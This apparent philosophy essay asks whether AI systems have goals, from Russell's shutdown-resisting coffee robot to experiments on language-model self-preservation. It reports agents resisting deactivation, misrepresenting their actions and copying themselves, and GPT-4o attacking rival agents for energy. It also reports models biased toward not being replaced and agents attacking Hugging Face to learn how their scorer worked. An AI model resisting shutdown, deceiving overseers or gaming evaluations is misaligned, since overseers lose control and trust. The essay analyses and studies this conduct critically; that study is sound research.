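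On Butlin's account, AlexNet is not sensitive to the later effects of its outputs. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it did, that effect would not influence training, because gradient descent compares each answer only with that picture's label. The Q-learner, by contrast, picks up the key because of what doing so led to before. We can explain this move by its contribution to the score over the whole game, and the explanation is about the whole system, since only the whole system plays games. Butlin thinks this is enough for the system to have a goal.

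On his account, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best has no goal, because its choices never change the situation it faces next. A robot that follows a programmer's route through a maze has none either, because it learned nothing. But a game-playing system whose weights the engineers have frozen still has goals, because its moves come from the right kind of learning.

The most awkward case is a mimic. Engineers could record what the Q-learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train another network to make the same moves. The two systems would behave identically, but Butlin says that only the Q-learner is an agent, because the mimic's training matched moves to situations without using any information about where the moves led. He likewise accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Anyone who was sure that Swampman wanted water will be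 inclined to say either that the mimic wants the chest too or that neither machine does. Someone who only needs to predict what the machines will do can ignore the difference.

Butlin's goals are also modest. They are standards by which a whole system's outputs succeed or fail, much as a function is a standard for a part, and he says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The Q-learner stores a number for picking up the key, which does not represent an open chest. Systems that learn what each action leads to and then search ahead more plausibly represent goals. R-Max, for example, keeps tables of expected results and rewards, and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence it can find within a fixed number of steps. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such systems can act for what can reasonably be called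 reasons.

### Language models trained in both ways

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Butlin likens this stage to supervised learning because the word that actually comes next serves as the correct answer. The model's predictions do not affect which text it receives next, so he concludes that this stage does not give it goals. When the model is later used to write a reply, each word it produces does become part of its input, so it would be useful to choose words for the sake of later ones, but this training never rewarded the model for doing so.

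Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned from people's judgements of its responses, but he does not say whether this made it an agent. The result of his test depends on what we count as an output. If each output is a complete reply to an unrelated question, the training resembles the slot machines and creates no goal. If each output is a single word, the training resembles the key and the chest, because an early word affects all the later ones and the rating depends on the whole sequence.

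The case is clearer when developers reward a model for finishing work that takes many steps. A model that repairs software might learn to start by running a test, which doesn't fix the fault but shows where it is. If rewards for successful repairs strengthened the habit of testing, testing is instrumental by Butlin's standard, and the model has a goal.

Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, as this kind of learning comes to explain more of what they do. A model with both kinds of training could therefore have goals behind some of its outputs and not others. It might write "please don't switch me off" because characters in stories say this, or because staying on helped it finish tasks during training. The plea is an action in Butlin's sense only in the second case, and a reader could not tell from the sentence which case it was.

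### The case against goals in machines that do not maintain themselves

Heylighen denies that either kind of training gives a language model values of its own. He grants it "acquired preferences", since it favours some responses over others, but not "inherent values", which he thinks require a system that has to keep producing itself. If a data centre loses power, the staff have to restore it because the model does nothing. Between prompts, the model is not running. It may reply to a hurtful message that it feels anxious, but its weights stay the same, and deleting the conversation removes the only trace of the upset. Heylighen does not expect a robot body to change this, because a body of hard, inert parts that needs only a charged battery is not vulnerable in the way an organism is.

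In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They say people associate the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. In their view, AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

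Daeyeol Lee, another neuroscientist, ties goals to self-replication. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* presents his view that brains act as agents for genes because brains cannot copy themselves. He sees AI systems as agents for people in the same way, and expects them to remain so until computers physically reproduce. Lee says present AI is not truly intelligent because it solves problems that people have chosen, rather than having its own goals and solving problems for its own sake.

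These are good reasons not to expect a built-in survival instinct, but they are weaker reasons to think a machine cannot have goals. A man who forgot each day overnight would still want his breakfast. Likewise, even if a deleted conversation leaves no trace, the model may have wanted something during it. Wanting things does not require the ability to reproduce either, since a mule is sterile and still wants hay. Lee's comparison even gives some reason to think a machine could have goals of its own. The Next Web notes that brains sometimes chase rewards that do nothing for the genes, as in addiction. If a brain can do this without being able to copy itself, the same inability would not prevent a machine from departing from what people wanted.

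### A robot that only wants to fetch coffee

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered Zador and LeCun in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 5%. The robot can expect a reward of 0.95 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button. It does this only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, not because it needs coffee to survive or because anyone gave it a survival instinct.

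LeCun replied that anyone clever enough to build such a robot would include safeguards. In the example, any penalty above 0.05 for pressing the button would be enough. Zador added that attacking people would rarely be the best plan, because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that people should also avoid building a robot that nobody could switch off. A penalty for pressing the button would not cover the force field, so the designers would have to anticipate every such method or make their safeguards general enough to cover them all.

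Russell and LeCun agreed on more than their tone suggested. Russell argued only that a machine can resist shutdown without any emotion or instinct. LeCun accepted that the robot would protect itself while it had coffee to deliver, but pointed out that this "self-preservation instinct" would disappear once the coffee arrived. He also thought that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. In Russell's example, the motive to avoid shutdown is exactly as strong as the expected loss from being shut down. Avoiding a 5% risk is worth 5% of the coffee's value, and avoiding a 50% risk would be worth half of it.

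### Goals that come from human writing

A language model might also pick up goals from people. People often write about what they want, and evolution shaped much of that. A model that learns to continue their writing has to reproduce the reasoning of people who are afraid, ambitious or protective of their children. Evolution could then influence what the model does even though the model was never selected for survival.

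Heylighen uses this route to explain why he expects language models to behave well. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong", because that is what people write. For the same reason, he thinks a model would never suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory. But he does not expect models to absorb a desire for power, partly because writers usually condemn crimes and coups.

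This seems too selective. Heylighen himself remarks that history is full of coups and poisonings, and historians and novelists describe them in detail, often from the plotter's point of view. If a model can learn decency from text, it can presumably learn scheming and self-preservation too. Later training on human ratings may encourage decency and discourage scheming, but that effect would come from the ratings rather than the text.

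It is less clear that what a model learns from text is a goal. Being able to continue both a miser's diary and a saint's does not mean that a model wants to hoard money and give it away. On the selected-effects theory, an inner state that makes a model write like someone afraid of death would have the function of predicting text, because training kept it for its help with prediction. On theories based on present organisation, the answer would depend instead on whether the state also guides what the model does when it has tools and a job to finish.

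### What tests of language models can distinguish

When a model tries to avoid shutdown, it may be imitating human behaviour, protecting its ability to finish a task, or pursuing survival as a final goal. These explanations lead to different predictions in some situations, though the imitation explanation rarely yields a definite one.

| Situation | Imitation | Instrumental reasoning | Survival as a final goal |
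|---|---|---|---|
| The task is over and shutdown follows | Whatever people or characters would do | No resistance | Resistance |
| A better system will take over the task | The same | Acceptance | Resistance |
| The same facts appear in a different style | Behaviour may change a lot | Little change | Little change |

In experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, AI agents in adversarial settings resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes this to instrumental reasoning by agents that have a goal, tools and awareness of their situation, but no survival instinct. That would be enough to explain the behaviour, but a model trained on many stories about computers resisting shutdown might do the same things, so the behaviour alone does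 not show that Chin is right.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares and gave them no task or goal. Each agent received a written description of its surroundings and replied with its thoughts and its next action. Staying still used 1 unit of energy, moving used 2 and reproducing used 150, while each energy source supplied 50. Agents that ran out of energy died. The prompt did list sharing, reproducing and attacking as options, and it stated that an agent could kill others for their energy. Where energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially.

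In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the experimenters added one sentence to the prompt saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

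Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly stopped attacking when an extra sentence made the situation a game. Imitation explains the change at least as well, because people in stories about starvation behave differently from people playing games. The number of trials also seems small. The paper does not state it, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spreads fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

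These agents had no task that survival could serve, unless they took the rules about energy and death as a hint that they were supposed to stay alive. The test is therefore some evidence against instrumental reasoning, but it does not show whether the agents were imitating or had survival as a final goal. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the survival reasoning found throughout human writing, and they leave open whether it reflects real goals or pattern matching.

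In another experiment, they instructed the models to collect treasure in the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. When poison lay across the route and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, four of the models complied in only 33.3% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83.3%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial.

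Agents that turned back may have preferred survival to the task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have no reason to go on if it expected to die before reaching it. GPT-4.1, which always complied, scored 6.7 for progress in the poison version and 14 on the safe route, so it may not have reached the treasure by going on. A poison that killed agents only after they had collected the treasure would separate the two motives, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would then have no reason to turn back, just as LeCun's robot can be expected to accept shutdown after delivering the coffee. The three models that always walked into the poison do not seem to have survival as an overriding goal.

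Some tests use prompts that encourage role-play. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tells the model that the scenario is a simulation, offers it two choices and asks for both the "superficial thoughts" it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. It then uses a second prompt to ask an evaluator whether a self-preservation instinct drove the final decision. A model with no goals could write sinister inner thoughts because the prompt suggests a character who has them, so a positive result would not rule out role-play.

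Prompt wording can also change how much models talk about survival. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) compared default prompts with extended ones and found more self-preservation language with the extended prompts in 10 of 12 models. Constraining prompts reduced it in most models. The paper concludes that the models were recombining traces of human talk about survival. The results fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because a model with a real goal of survival might also talk about it more when given an extended prompt.

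*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence that text can be enough. The researchers used supervised learning to train models on single replies that treated continued operation as worth preserving. In one training example, the model is asked "Are you alive?" and replies that it is not biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns with another model, and a judge scored the conversations from 1 to 10. The most strongly affected models argued for their own continuation in these conversations too. One conversation scored 8 for clear advocacy, although the model did not refuse to be replaced or deceive anyone.

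In this case we know that the experimenters produced the behaviour by training the models to imitate it. On Butlin's account this training created no goal, yet the models gave instrumental-sounding reasons for staying on. A model's arguments against shutdown are therefore poor evidence that it has reasoned its way to self-preservation or that survival is its final goal.

Behaviour outside tests of self-preservation can look more clearly like a means to an end. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 seemed driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked. This looks more like instrumental reasoning about the evaluation than a drive to survive, though it does not show what final goal the agents had, if any.

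*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same model judge whether to replace an AI system, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. A fair judge should give the same recommendation in both roles. The test counts how often a model recommends keeping the current system when it is that system, but replacing it when it is the candidate. General caution about change can't explain this pattern, because it would favour the current system in both roles. As the system in use, the models invented risks of switching, such as the cost of integrating new software, but they dismissed such risks when they were the candidate.

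A model whose only goal was to get the work done well would have no reason to change its recommendation with its role, so the reversals are evidence against that kind of instrumental reasoning. The models could still be imitating people, who also find reasons to keep their own jobs. The bias was strongest when the two systems differed in performance by less than 2%. Part of that may be noise, because a model that chose at random in each role would show this pattern of reversal a quarter of the time, and answers are more likely to be inconsistent when the options are close. Comparing these reversals with those in the opposite direction would show how much is noise. Any remaining bias looks more like a small preference that tips close decisions than a final goal of surviving, which would give a model just as much reason to resist a rival that was 20% better.
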